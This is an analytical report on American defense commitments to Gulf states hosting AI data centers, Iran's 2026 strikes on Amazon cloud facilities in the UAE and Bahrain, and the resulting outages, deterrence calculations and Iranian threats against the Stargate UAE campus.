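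The letter of intent that the US and UAE defense ministers signed during Trump's 2025 visit was supposed to turn this title into a fuller partnership. Breaking Defense's *US and UAE ink agreement formalizing major defense partnership* (2025) quotes the joint statement, in which the two countries commit to developing a "structured roadmap" for closer military cooperation. That commitment falls far short of a promise to fight. The most practical part may be the UAE's entry into a program that pairs foreign armed forces with the National Guard of an American state. The Air National Guard lists integrated air and missile defense among the areas the program should help with.

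Trump unveiled the AI campus on the same trip, but the Pentagon's statement on the defense partnership did not mention AI cooperation, as Kurdistan24's *US, UAE Announce ‘Major Defense Partnership’* reported.

| Host | Document | What triggers it | Response required | Critical infrastructure named? | Role of Congress | How a president can drop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | C-SIPA, 2023 | External aggression, or the threat of it | Meet at once and decide on a response together | No | Notified, no vote | Give notice after five years; leave six months later |
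| Qatar | Executive order, 2025 | Armed attack on territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure | All lawful and appropriate measures, military if necessary | Yes, without a definition | None | Revoke it at any time |
| Saudi Arabia | Strategic Defense Agreement, 2025 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Not in the official summaries | No Senate vote before signing | Unpublished |
| UAE | Cooperation agreement in force from 2019; partner status, 2024; letter of intent, 2025 | None in the public descriptions | None in the public descriptions | Not in the public descriptions | No vote on the status or the letter | Stop pursuing the partnership |

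In its published documents, the United States has promised the least to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the two hosts with the largest AI plans. C-SIPA, its agreement with Bahrain, is hard to leave but requires very little. The executive order on Qatar requires a good deal, but a president could cancel it quickly.

### Whether any pledge covers data centers

None of C-SIPA, the Qatar order and the White House summary of the Saudi agreement mentions data centers. The Qatar order comes closest because it refers to "critical infrastructure". That phrase matters in practice because Microsoft opened a cloud region in Doha in 2022 and Google opened one there in 2023.

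Without a definition of critical infrastructure, Qatar and the United States could disagree about which data centers qualify. The US government treats information technology as a critical infrastructure sector at home. A data center that runs hospital records or bank payments in Doha would qualify under almost any definition. A cluster that trains models for a foreign company might not, because daily life in Qatar doesn't depend on it.

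The definition of "critical infrastructure" hardly matters for a missile attack on a data center in Doha, because the order covers any armed attack on Qatari territory. The term would matter more when the territory itself isn't attacked, such as when a cable is damaged outside Qatari waters, if the president considered the damage an armed attack.

Naming data centers would therefore change the legal position less than the political one. A president who had publicly promised to defend the Abu Dhabi campus would find it more embarrassing to do nothing after an attack on it, and Iran would know that. But naming some sites might suggest that the United States would not defend others. Critics made a similar complaint about Acheson's 1950 speech, which appeared to leave South Korea outside the area the United States would defend. A phrase such as "any data center operated by an American company"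 would avoid an incomplete list, but it would commit the United States to defending hundreds of buildings, and an attacker might doubt that the country would fight over the smallest ones.

### What Washington did in 2026

On 5 March, five days into the war, Bahrain, the United States and Britain consulted under C-SIPA. nasser.bh, the website of Bahrain's national security adviser, Shaikh Nasser bin Hamad Al Khalifa, describes these as "extraordinary consultations under Article II", the clause for emergencies. But *Bahrain, UK, U.S. Hold Virtual C-SIPA Defence Working Group Meeting* (2026), from CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, calls them a Defence Working Group meeting, the name of a forum that already meets every year. Shaikh Nasser, the American regional commander and the head of the British armed forces discussed the Iranian attacks and the need to work together.

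The parties fulfilled the one firm duty in C-SIPA, which is to meet. The war is a poor test of the rest of these pledges because the United States was already bombing Iran for its own reasons. Nobody can tell which strikes, if any, it would have carried out solely for Bahrain or Qatar.

The Houthis' renewed attacks on Saudi Arabia later in the year tested the US commitment more clearly. On 23 September, after several weeks of missile and drone attacks, reporters asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio whether Trump would take further action against the Houthis. *US will honour defense commitments to Saudi Arabia, Rubio says* (Arab News, 2026) quotes his reply about the defense agreement: "We are living up to those commitments now." He declined to discuss military options.

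Twelve days later, as Saudi-backed Yemeni forces were trying to retake territory near a strategic strait, reporters asked whether the United States would provide air support. Rubio said that Washington intended to live by its agreement with Saudi Arabia and added, "I won't discuss details further than that", according to IANS's *US backs Saudi right to defend against Houthis* (2026). On 1 November a reporter asked what guarantees the Gulf states would have if American strikes on Iran resumed. Ali (2026) reports in *Rubio reaffirms U.S. defense commitments to Saudi Arabia amid Gulf tensions* that Rubio pointed to American forces in the region and to existing arrangements. The question also named the UAE, but the only agreement Rubio cited was with Saudi Arabia. Whether to join Saudi strikes on the Houthis was for the president to decide.

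After Abqaiq, Trump had denied promising to protect the Saudis. Rubio now said three times that there was a promise, but not what it was. Vagueness can deter an attacker who does not know what would trigger a response, but the Houthis were already attacking and had seen what followed. If the United States was keeping its commitments in September, as Rubio said, those commitments did not include stopping the attacks by force.

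Rubio also described American forces protecting merchant ships and working with Gulf states on defenses against missiles and drones. This may be close to what the Saudis wanted. In *What Washington's defense pledge to Saudi Arabia means as Houthi attacks intensify* (Malvisi, 2026), Abdulaziz Sager, who heads a Saudi research center, listed Riyadh's expectations as timely equipment, intelligence and operational support. The United States could provide all of these without bombing Yemen itself.

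Washington also had a reason to hold back, because it was negotiating with Iran, which arms the Houthis. American envoys had met mediators in New York the day before Rubio's September remarks, and a senior Iranian official had offered to reopen the Strait of Hormuz within days if the United States eased its military pressure and lifted its blockade, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio says US committed to Saudi defense agreement amid Houthi threat*. A new campaign in Yemen could have upset those talks. Any host state runs the same risk that its protector may put other goals with the attacker ahead of punishing the attack.

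Trump met representatives of the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman) and six other countries in New York that same week. Belbagi (2026) notes in *What the US-GCC summit means for regional security* that the meeting produced no new joint commitments and no timetable for ending the conflict. Belbagi still thinks the Gulf states are getting the security they asked for piece by piece, through arms approvals and naval escorts, but questions whether it will outlast the war. Such help lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but it does less to make an attacker fear retaliation.

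### The Mecca agreement

By then Saudi Arabia had found additional protectors. On 7 August 2026 it signed the Mecca Joint Defense Agreement with Turkey and Pakistan, which expanded on the pact it had made with Pakistan after the Doha strike. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, and Turkey has a large army, a growing arms industry and NATO membership. Cheema and Hage Ali (2026), in *The Mecca Agreement Unpacked*, interpret the agreement as an attempt to prevent a security vacuum in the Gulf. *The Saudi-Turkish-Pakistani Mecca Agreement* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, says that new reports of plans to scale back American involvement in the Middle East emerged soon after the signing.

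In the joint statement that day, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Pakistan ink ‘joint defense’ agreement* (2026), the three governments promised to regard an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The full text became public in October, when the Turkish government sent it to parliament. Business Standard's *Mutual defence, intel sharing part of the Mecca defence pact* (2026) describes several of the pact's 16 articles. If anyone threatens the territory, sovereignty or borders of one party, all three must "use all necessary means to eliminate such threat(s)". They also agreed to share intelligence and to supply each other with weapons, ammunition, fuel and spare parts in war and peace. No party may leave the pact for ten years.

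As written, this agreement is stronger than anything the United States has published for a Gulf state. A threat is enough to trigger it, as with C-SIPA, but the parties must then act as well as meet. The clause on armed attack applies to any attack that originates abroad, which would include a drone from Yemen or a missile from Iran. The articles that Business Standard describes do not mention data centers or critical infrastructure, but a strike on a Humain data center would be a strike on Saudi territory.

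The signatories have interpreted these duties much more loosely. After the Houthi attacks in September, Pakistan and Turkey supported Riyadh in public but tried to stay out of the war in Yemen, according to Arab Center Washington DC's *How Smaller GCC States Are Navigating the Mecca Defense Agreement* (2026), which also questions whether mutual defense is the pact's main purpose. During the debate in the Turkish parliament, Fuat Oktay, a senior lawmaker from the governing party, said the pact would not automatically send soldiers abroad, as Bianet's *Mekke Anlaşması Meclis’te* (2026) reported.

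Turkey had not yet ratified the agreement in September, so it would be unfair to call its caution then a broken promise. Its parliament approved the pact in early November with votes from both the government's side and the main opposition party, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Parliament approves defense pact with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan*. Because of that broad support, a change of government is less likely to undo the pact than to undo the American pledges. President Erdogan completed the ratification on 27 November, the day the three countries were due to begin a meeting in Islamabad, according to Reuters' *Erdogan completes Turkey's ratification of Mecca defence pact* (2026). The Houthis were still attacking Saudi Arabia that month, and Turkey had not decided how much military support to give, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s parliament ratifies Mecca pact in boost to Saudi Arabia*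 (2026). What Turkey sends, and how soon, will be much better evidence of its commitment than the text of the pact.

Iranian lawmaker Ebrahim Rezaei has already dismissed the pact as a "paper agreement", according to New Lines Magazine's *Fearing Iran, Saudi Arabia Looks to Draw Turkey and Nuclear-Armed Pakistan Closer*. The article describes one way a protector can answer such doubts, which is to make it harder for itself to back down. When Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt began a boycott of Qatar in 2017, Turkey sent more troops to its base in Doha within days, so that an attack on Qatar would also have been an attack on Turkish soldiers. Nobody invaded Qatar, although it is uncertain whether anyone had meant to. Saudi Arabia, which Turkey has now promised to defend, was one of the states Turkey was trying to deter.

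The UAE, Qatar and Bahrain are outside the pact. Pakistan has described it as open to others, according to PBS's *Pakistan says new defense pact with Saudi Arabia and Turkey is purely* (2026). For now, the Emirati campus gains nothing from it. An attacker that took the Mecca promise seriously might even prefer an Emirati data center to a similar Saudi one.

### Whether American protection made the hosts safer

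Critics of the American presence argue that it brings the Gulf states more attacks than it prevents. The attack on Al Udeid supports their argument, because Iran fired at Qatar in response to American bombing that the Qataris had no say in. In 2026 Iran again responded to American strikes by attacking American bases, this time across the whole region, and soon afterwards it attacked data centers.

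The evidence that written pledges led to attacks is much weaker. Trump signed the Qatar order after both of the 2025 attacks, so it cannot have caused either. Saudi Arabia had no public American guarantee when Abqaiq was attacked, but the United States was already using sanctions to try to cut off Iran's oil exports. Iran seems to choose its targets based on what is located there and what the United States is doing, and a written pledge doesn't change either.

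Defenders of the arrangement can point to the American crews who helped stop nearly every missile fired at Al Udeid in 2025 and both of those fired at Abu Dhabi on 24 January 2022. Abqaiq had no American battery, and there is no sign that anyone shot down any of the weapons fired at it. This comparison makes Patriot look somewhat more effective than it is, because the crews at Al Udeid had warning and faced ballistic missiles, which Patriot can intercept, whereas the weapons at Abqaiq flew low and arrived without warning. An attacker who wanted to destroy a data center would probably use the same approach as the attack on Abqaiq.

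Both sides can be right, because a base changes two terms of the earlier inequality. It raises G, the attacker's gain, since a successful strike also hurts the United States, and its interceptors lower p, the chance of success. If a base raises the gain from 10 to 15, for example, the interceptors must cut the chance of success from 0.5 to about 0.33 to keep the attack from becoming more tempting. A data center may face the added risk without getting much of the protection. Iran's reasons for attacking apply to the whole host country, but a Patriot battery protects only a limited area and is there primarily to protect the base.

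A host could try to keep American interceptors and avoid Iranian retaliation by refusing to let American aircraft attack Iran from its territory. This would work only if Iran believed the host was enforcing the ban and chose to spare it in return. Iran would have difficulty verifying the ban, because interceptors, tankers and bombers can all use the same base and Iran has no inspectors there.

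## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers, 2026

Between 1 March and 24 July 2026, Iran attacked buildings that house Amazon's cloud service, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the UAE and Bahrain on as many as eight days. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, an industry body, considers the March strikes the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud provider. Sources disagree about the dates and the number of attacks. Amazon said little after the first week and Bahrain said even less, while Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed at least one strike that the host government flatly denied.

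### The March drones

Most accounts date the first three strikes to 1 March. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, reports that drones hit two Emirati data centers before sunrise that day and that debris damaged a third, in Bahrain, the same morning. But IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a copy of Amazon's own status log for the UAE, records objects striking the first Emirati data center at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which was about 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. The "before sunrise" timing may come from someone mistaking Pacific time for local time.

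The second Emirati data center began to fail about 17 hours later, at around 10 a.m. on 2 March. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the log for Bahrain, shows that trouble began there within minutes. It was still the evening of 1 March in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters, which may be why so many accounts use that date. The log records when services failed, so the drones could have arrived somewhat earlier. The most likely sequence is one strike on 1 March and two the next morning.

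Amazon took a day and a half to attribute the damage to drones. It first reported a "localized power issue", then objects that had caused sparks and a fire. Late on 2 March, Pacific time, it said that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) noted. It also said that a drone strike near a facility in Bahrain had damaged it.

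Iran's clearest early claim of responsibility was for the Bahrain site, the only one of the three that it had not hit directly. According to Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, the Fars News Agency wrote on Telegram that Iran had targeted the site to find out how such centers support the enemy's military and intelligence work.

### Bahrain on 23 March and 1 April

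On 23 March Amazon told Reuters that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain region (Bensinger, *Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*, 2026). It confirmed the disruption to AFP the next day without giving a location or describing any damage (AFP, *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026). Amazon's public dashboard did not list the disruption as a new event (w.media, *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*, 2026), and most lists of the strikes omit it.

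The region may not have failed completely that day. Markovic (2026) writes in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that the loss of a second Bahraini zone took the whole region offline in April.

The next strike came on 1 April, and the IRGC claimed responsibility. According to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*, Bahrain's Interior Ministry said civil defense teams were putting out a fire at a company's facility "as a result of the Iranian aggression" but did not name the company, and Amazon declined to comment. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle's Dubai data center* (2026) identifies the site as the Hamala headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms operator, which hosts Amazon equipment. Al Bawaba describes the weapons as missiles, while the Indian broadcaster NDTV cites a Financial Times report of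 a drone.

The IRGC also claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai on 2 April. The Dubai government's media office called the reports false, according to China Daily (2026). The IRGC's claim alone is not enough evidence to add this strike to the list, although governments at war have reasons to deny damage.

There was probably no attack on 30 April, the date CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) gives for an "initial" strike on Bahrain. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) shows that Amazon updated its dashboard that day and had not updated it again as of July. CNN seems to have mistaken the date of the update for the date of the damage.

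### Missiles in July

After the ceasefire collapsed, Iran turned from drones to heavier weapons. By 18 July the IRGC had claimed to have destroyed Bahrain's main "AI hub" with ballistic missiles and drones, according to Lenta.ru's *Иран ударил ракетами по главному ИИ-хабу США* (2026). On 21 July it announced that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain. Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) reported no immediate comment from Bahrain, the United States or Amazon. The IRGC made similar claims on 22 and 24 July, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran military says attacked US bases in Jordan, Kuwait* (2026), but neither Amazon nor Bahrain confirmed them.

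Most of these repeated announcements of destruction reflect hits on two different sites. The conflict monitor ACLED dates hits on a Batelco data center that hosts Amazon's cloud to 18 and 21 July, and hits on Amazon's own site at Zallaq to 22 and 24 July, according to *卫星图像显示亚马逊巴林数据中心遭伊朗导弹重创* (2026), a summary of the evidence by the Chinese financial site 中财网. ICTbusiness places the Batelco data center in the town of Askar.

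The IRGC published detailed satellite pictures of damage at both sites through the Tasnim news agency. Bloomberg checked them against coarser images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which also showed damage, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. The images confirm that missiles damaged both sites, but not that the sites were destroyed. Ars Technica's *Iran struck Amazon data centers again amid widening war, satellites show* (2026) reports that the United States had pressed American companies and Europe to restrict satellite images of the region.

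In the table, a dash means that press accounts report nothing.

| Date | Site | Amazon | Host government | Independent evidence | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 March | Two sites in the UAE | Drones "directly struck" both | Fire crews cut the power at the first site, by Amazon's account | Outages at banks and apps | Attacks meant to identify the sites' military role |
| 2 March | One site in Bahrain | A drone hit close by | – | Customers' outages | Deliberate, according to Fars |
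| 23 March | Bahrain, site unknown | Drone activity disrupted the region | – | – | – |
| 1 April | Bahrain, Batelco at Hamala | Declined to comment | Fire at an unnamed company after an Iranian attack | – | Claimed by the IRGC |
| 18 and 21 July | Bahrain, Batelco at Askar | No comment | No comment | ACLED's dates; satellite images of damage | Claimed as destroyed |
| 22 and 24 July | Bahrain, Amazon at Zallaq | No comment | No comment | ACLED's dates; satellite images of damage | Claimed as destroyed |

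### How the damage spread

At the first Emirati site, the strike started a fire. The fire department cut power to the building and its backup generators while fighting it, so every server there lost power, including any that the fire had not reached. Across the three sites, Amazon reported structural damage, broken power supplies and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Its engineers had to repair buildings, cooling and electrical systems, and needed permission from the local authorities to switch the power back on.

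For most of a day, the Emirati region's design worked. Amazon moved traffic to the other two zones, and customers who had spread their work across zones kept running. The company advised everyone else to use one of those two zones, but one of them went down the next morning, cutting off the customers who had chosen it.

Amazon built S3, its main storage service, to survive "the total loss of a single Availability Zone". When the second zone failed, customers could no longer reliably store or retrieve files anywhere in the region. Many of Amazon's other services depend on S3 and on a database service called DynamoDB, so customers in the undamaged third zone could not start new machines, though their existing ones kept running. The website that customers use to control their machines also broke down when they needed it to move their work elsewhere.

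A rough calculation shows why a design meant for accidents did so badly against drones. Suppose each of three zones has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day. The chance that at least two fail on the same day is then about

3 × 0.001² = 0.000003

or once in roughly 900 years. If Iran instead sent one drone at each zone and each had an even chance of getting through, the region would lose at least two zones half the time (3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 0.5). Amazon keeps a region's zones within 100 kilometers of one another so that data passes between them quickly, according to Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*. That distance makes little difference to a drone that has already crossed the Gulf.

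The attacks disrupted about 60 Amazon services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Affected companies included the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem, the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake, and three large Emirati banks. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes the effects as regional and global. Chan calls them localized and limited, which fits better because nearly all the known victims serve customers in the Gulf.

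By 2 March, Amazon was telling customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe, and by 3 March it strongly recommended moving all work out of the Middle East. Christian notes that many government agencies, banks and hospitals could not follow this advice because they must by law keep their data inside the country, so they had to wait for repairs. Outages at these institutions are often the most harmful to the host state.

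### What was still offline in September

Amazon estimated on 1 March that repairs would take hours, and on 2 March that they would take at least a day. On 30 April it announced that neither region could support customers' applications, that recovery would take several more months and that it had suspended billing, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). In mid-September, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described the data centers in both countries as still offline.

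On 15 September Amazon acknowledged that it had permanently lost some customer data. Markovic reports that Amazon could not restore anything customers had stored only in the Bahrain region, where damage across several zones exceeded what its backup design could withstand. In the UAE, it lost the data that customers had stored only in the zone Iran hit first. Amazon planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

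Amazon was still working on the UAE's other two zones, according to a copy of its statement on StatusGator. These included the zone that had been running normally in early March, which Amazon now listed as "affected" without explaining what had gone wrong.

Most customers had already moved by then, using backups or copying whatever they could still reach. Those who had kept everything in one place lost the most. MongoDB, which runs databases for other companies, had warned customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that it could neither move nor restore data held only in Bahrain. Aramco repaired Abqaiq within weeks in 2019, and the only permanent loss was some oil production. By contrast, six months after the first strikes on its data centers, Amazon could not give a date for full service in either country.

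### Whether the attacks were deliberate, and what Iran wanted

RUSI judges it "highly likely" that Iran aimed at the Emirati data centers. Iran's drones could easily hit something that large, and it had struck other Gulf targets fairly precisely. Two stray drones would also be unlikely to hit separate data centers belonging to the same company within a day. It is less clear whether Iran intended the first damage in Bahrain. A drone that lands next to a data center may have missed it or been aimed at something else, and Fars could have claimed an accident as a success. By July there was little doubt that Iran was targeting Amazon, because the IRGC was naming the company in its statements and hitting the same sites twice.

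RUSI suggests three motives for the strikes. The first is economic pressure. The Gulf states have spent heavily to present themselves as safe places for foreign technology companies, and attacks on data centers make investors reconsider. Iran could have achieved much of this by hitting any foreign-owned site, but American technology companies also drive the American stock market, so hitting them puts pressure on Trump. Iran may have hoped that enough economic damage to Gulf governments and American investors would make the United States stop bombing. In April the IRGC threatened to punish more companies, and more severely, if the attacks on Iranians continued.

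Iran may also have had a military aim. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Pentagon, and the American military ran Anthropic's AI model Claude on Amazon's cloud for some intelligence work, according to Kahn. But RUSI thinks it very unlikely that Iran knew whether these buildings handled military work. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware, said that the more sensitive government workloads stay in the United States, although contractors' data in the Gulf may have been affected. To learn anything from the attack, Iran would have had to notice American or Israeli forces struggling afterwards, and there is no public sign that those forces struggled.

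The third motive RUSI suggests is disruption. When a bank's app fails, the war affects people far from any explosion. This could help explain the March strikes, which interrupted payments and deliveries. It cannot explain the July strikes, because customers had moved by then and Tom's Hardware reported that the new attacks had no apparent effect on Amazon's services.

Imposing costs is the motive that best fits the whole series of strikes. By hitting an empty data center again, Iran warns Amazon that rebuilding it may be a waste of money and warns other companies against building their own. The IRGC gave more immediate reasons. It described the 21 July attack as retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, and said that Amazon served American military intelligence. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that from Iran's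 point of view Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it". The International Court of Justice took a much narrower view of when American-owned ships count as American, but an attacker can ignore the Court when choosing targets.

It matters for deterrence whether Iran's surviving leaders ordered the March strikes or a junior commander chose the targets, although RUSI considers the question largely irrelevant. A threat against Tehran can prevent an attack only if leaders there control the drones, and they may not have in the first days of the war, with Khamenei and many senior commanders dead.

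### Strikes on Iranian data centers

Iran's data centers came under attack too, but the evidence doesn't support CNN's claim that the United States "responded by attacking one of Iran's" after Iran bombarded its neighbors' data centers. Such a response would be the only known American strike carried out in answer to an attack on a data center. The Iranian site in CNN's count belonged to a bank in Tehran, according to 凤凰网's *美伊战事新变化* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CNN report, and the strike on it appears to have had a different purpose.

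The bank was almost certainly Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays the salaries of Iran's military and the IRGC. The Jerusalem Post reported that a strike hit its data center on 11 March while it was processing those payments, a day after an apparent cyberattack on Sepah and another state bank. NDTV describes the weapon as a missile "apparently" fired by American or Israeli forces. Geopolitical Monitor attributes the strike to both countries and describes it as part of a year-long campaign against Iran's banks that has included sanctions, hacking and now bombing. Stopping soldiers' pay during a war would be a sufficient motive for the strike, regardless of what had happened to Amazon.

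Iran's central military command blamed the United States and Israel for the attack on the bank and threatened to retaliate against economic and banking targets linked to them, according to Reuters' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026).

On 6 April another strike damaged a data center at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, which supported Iran's national AI platform. Iranian state media blamed Israel and the United States, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). The data center was the nearest Iranian equivalent to the AI sites that Gulf states want to build. Israel had said it would attack military facilities that it alleged were inside Iranian universities, so its stated reason did not involve Amazon either.

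CNN counted at least five data centers hit by the two sides. If the reports are right, the two sides hit at least seven: two in the UAE, three in Bahrain and two in Iran. The unnamed Bahraini site from March may be one of those three or an eighth data center.

### Who responded

No American official is on public record citing the data centers as a reason for any strike on Iran, although the United States was bombing Iran before, during and after the attacks on Amazon. It gave other reasons for its July strikes. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Complete New Round of Retaliatory Strikes Against Iran* (2026) describes attacks on more than 80 targets on 7 July as an "immediate response" to Iranian attacks on merchant vessels. Later that month, CENTCOM said it had also targeted the IRGC forces behind an attack on American troops in Jordan on 17 July.

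The timing also makes a separate response unlikely. American forces hit Iran for the thirteenth night in a row on 23 July, according to *US military says it completed 13th consecutive night of strikes on Iran* (Singh, 2026). The nightly bombing therefore began around 11 July, a week before Iran hit the first Bahraini site that month. American commanders may have privately added a target or two because of the strikes on Amazon, but Iran would have had no obvious way to tell those bombs from the rest, and so no reason to connect them with data centers.

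Bahrain consulted the United States and Britain under their security agreement on 5 March, three days after the drone damaged Amazon's site there, but the meeting covered Iran's attacks on the country in general. In April the Interior Ministry would not name the company whose facility was on fire, and in July Bahrain did not comment. Saying so little may have calmed investors, but it did not help Washington make a case for collective self-defense.

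Ars Technica reports that by late July several Gulf states were exchanging strikes with Iran or its allies. Iran had also attacked airports, hotels and oil facilities in the region, so there is little reason to think the fighting was over cloud servers in particular.

Amazon's own response did the most for its customers. The company helped them move their computing out of the region, and it said that by late March many were already operating from other parts of the world. This reduced what Iran could gain from another strike but did not protect the data centers.

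### Did deterrence fail, or had nobody tried it?

It is easy to argue that deterrence failed. The United States, with the most powerful military in the world, was already at war with Iran, yet Iran repeatedly attacked Amazon's data centers, used heavier weapons each time the campaign resumed, and boasted about the results. The sites' American ownership and chips and the American bases nearby did not deter it. Each strike that drew no specific response gave Iran more reason to expect that the next would draw none either.

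Deterrence requires a threat, and nobody had threatened Iran over data centers or promised to spare it anything if it left them alone. The extra chance of retaliation, r in the earlier inequality, was therefore close to zero.

Deterrence by denial had hardly been tried at these sites. The UAE's national air defenses failed to stop at least two drones, and the data centers' own guards, fences, alarms and cameras protected only against intruders on the ground. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by Kahn, suggested that companies determined to expand in the Middle East might need missile defense for their data centers.

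The reply is convincing for the March strikes. The war had opened with the killing of Iran's supreme leader, so Washington had few threats left that would have frightened his successors more, and a data center was a minor target compared with an air base. It would be unfair to treat those strikes as a test of a promise the United States had not made.

It is less convincing for July. The ceasefire that began on 17 June gave Washington three weeks in which a threat might have deterred Iran, because Iran would have risked renewed bombing by ignoring it. By then it was clear that Iran was willing to attack data centers. The United States could have said publicly that it would fight to protect them, as it did for merchant ships, but there is no sign that it did.

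The July strikes also suggest that Iran had little fear of a separate response. In the earlier example, a successful attack was worth 10 to the attacker, half of attacks succeeded, and the punishment was a loss of 40. If hitting an already empty data center was worth only 1 and the other numbers stayed the same, Iran's expected gain was 0.5, and just over a 1 percent added chance of retaliation should have deterred it. Iran attacked four times in a week, so either it thought the chance was lower than that, or it valued frightening off investors far more than the damage to the servers would suggest.

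Iran's choice of company explains the pattern of strikes at least as well as America's choice of which countries to protect. Qatar had the strongest American security pledge in the Gulf, and press accounts describe no strike on the Microsoft and Google cloud regions in Doha. But there are also no reports of hits on Microsoft's data centers in the UAE, which had no such pledge. Amazon's cloud regions in the Middle East are in the UAE, Bahrain and Israel, so it had none in Qatar for Iran to strike.

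## Iran's threat against Stargate UAE

Iran attacked data centers and also announced which ones it might attack next. It published lists of technology sites and companies, and on 3 April 2026 it threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a half-built campus in Abu Dhabi, if the United States bombed Iranian power plants. Iran was drawing a red line of its own to deter strikes on those plants.

### The target lists

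After the first strikes on Amazon, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of what the IRGC considered "legitimate targets". RUSI reports that the list included offices and infrastructure belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal, cites a CSIS count that Iran's list had grown by March to 29 sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. It included the Qatari sites despite Trump's pledge to defend Qatar's critical infrastructure.

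A few days before the April video, the IRGC named 18 technology companies as military targets, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) describes all 18 as American. But Responsible Statecraft reports that G42 was one of two non-American firms on the IRGC's target list, so either that description is inaccurate or G42 was on a different list.

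After the 1 April strike on Bahrain, the IRGC threatened to punish more of these companies, but only "if the assassinations continue", according to The Express Tribune's *IRGC says 'attacked, destroyed' Amazon cloud computing centre in Bahrain*. Power plants became part of the threat a day later.

### The video of 3 April

In late March, Trump gave Iran two days to reopen the Strait of Hormuz or face attacks on its power plants. Hours before the deadline, he announced talks and a five-day pause, although Iranian media denied that any negotiations were under way (Usaini, 2026). He then resumed his threats against the plants.

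Iran replied with a video in which an IRGC spokesman, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari, threatened "complete and utter annihilation". In the remarks quoted in Ynetnews' *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning*, he threatened Israel's power stations and information technology, along with "all similar companies in the region with American shareholders". Those remarks do not mention Stargate, but the description covers G42 because Silver Lake has a stake in it. The video then zoomed in on the desert near Abu Dhabi and showed the campus from above, with a caption boasting that Google could not hide it. The site does not appear on Google Maps.

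The Next Web and Small Wars Journal report that Iran threatened to attack the campus if the United States carried out Trump's threat to bomb power plants and desalination plants. In Ynetnews' translation, Zolfaghari's wording was looser. He promised retaliation if the United States "continues its threats regarding Iran's power plants", and also warned of a decisive response to "any damage" to power infrastructure. Trump was still making threats on 6 April and Iran had not attacked the campus, so the bombing of power plants is probably closer to what Iran meant.

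Iran's threat could influence the United States only if Washington cared about losing the campus. In April the buildings were probably close to empty, because the first Nvidia chips arrived only in May. The Next Web repeats an unconfirmed figure of up to 500,000 chips at the site. Most of the planned $30 billion had not yet been spent. Losing the campus would have hurt the UAE more than the United States, yet the UAE had little say over whether American aircraft bombed Iranian power plants. According to Responsible Statecraft, Washington had not consulted the Gulf states even about starting the war.

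The earlier inequality also applies when the United States is the attacker. Suppose bombing the power plants was sure to succeed and worth 10 to Washington, which valued the campus at 5. Even certain retaliation against the campus would not have deterred the bombing. If the campus were full of chips and worth 30, an added one-in-three chance of retaliation would be enough to deter it. Each shipment of chips therefore makes Iran's threat against the campus a stronger deterrent.

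### Whether either side held back

Pakistan brokered a truce that suspended the fighting on 8 April, five days after the video and ten weeks before the June ceasefire agreement. There is no public report that Iran has struck the campus.

It is harder to establish whether the United States bombed power plants. On 22 April Iran's deputy energy minister said that American and Israeli attacks had targeted more than 2,000 points in the electricity network and killed 12 power workers, according to The Express Tribune's *Over 2,000 sites targeted in US-Israeli attacks on Iran’s power infrastructure* (2026). Power infrastructure also includes lines and substations, and the total does not show how many of the points were plants or how many were attacked after the video.

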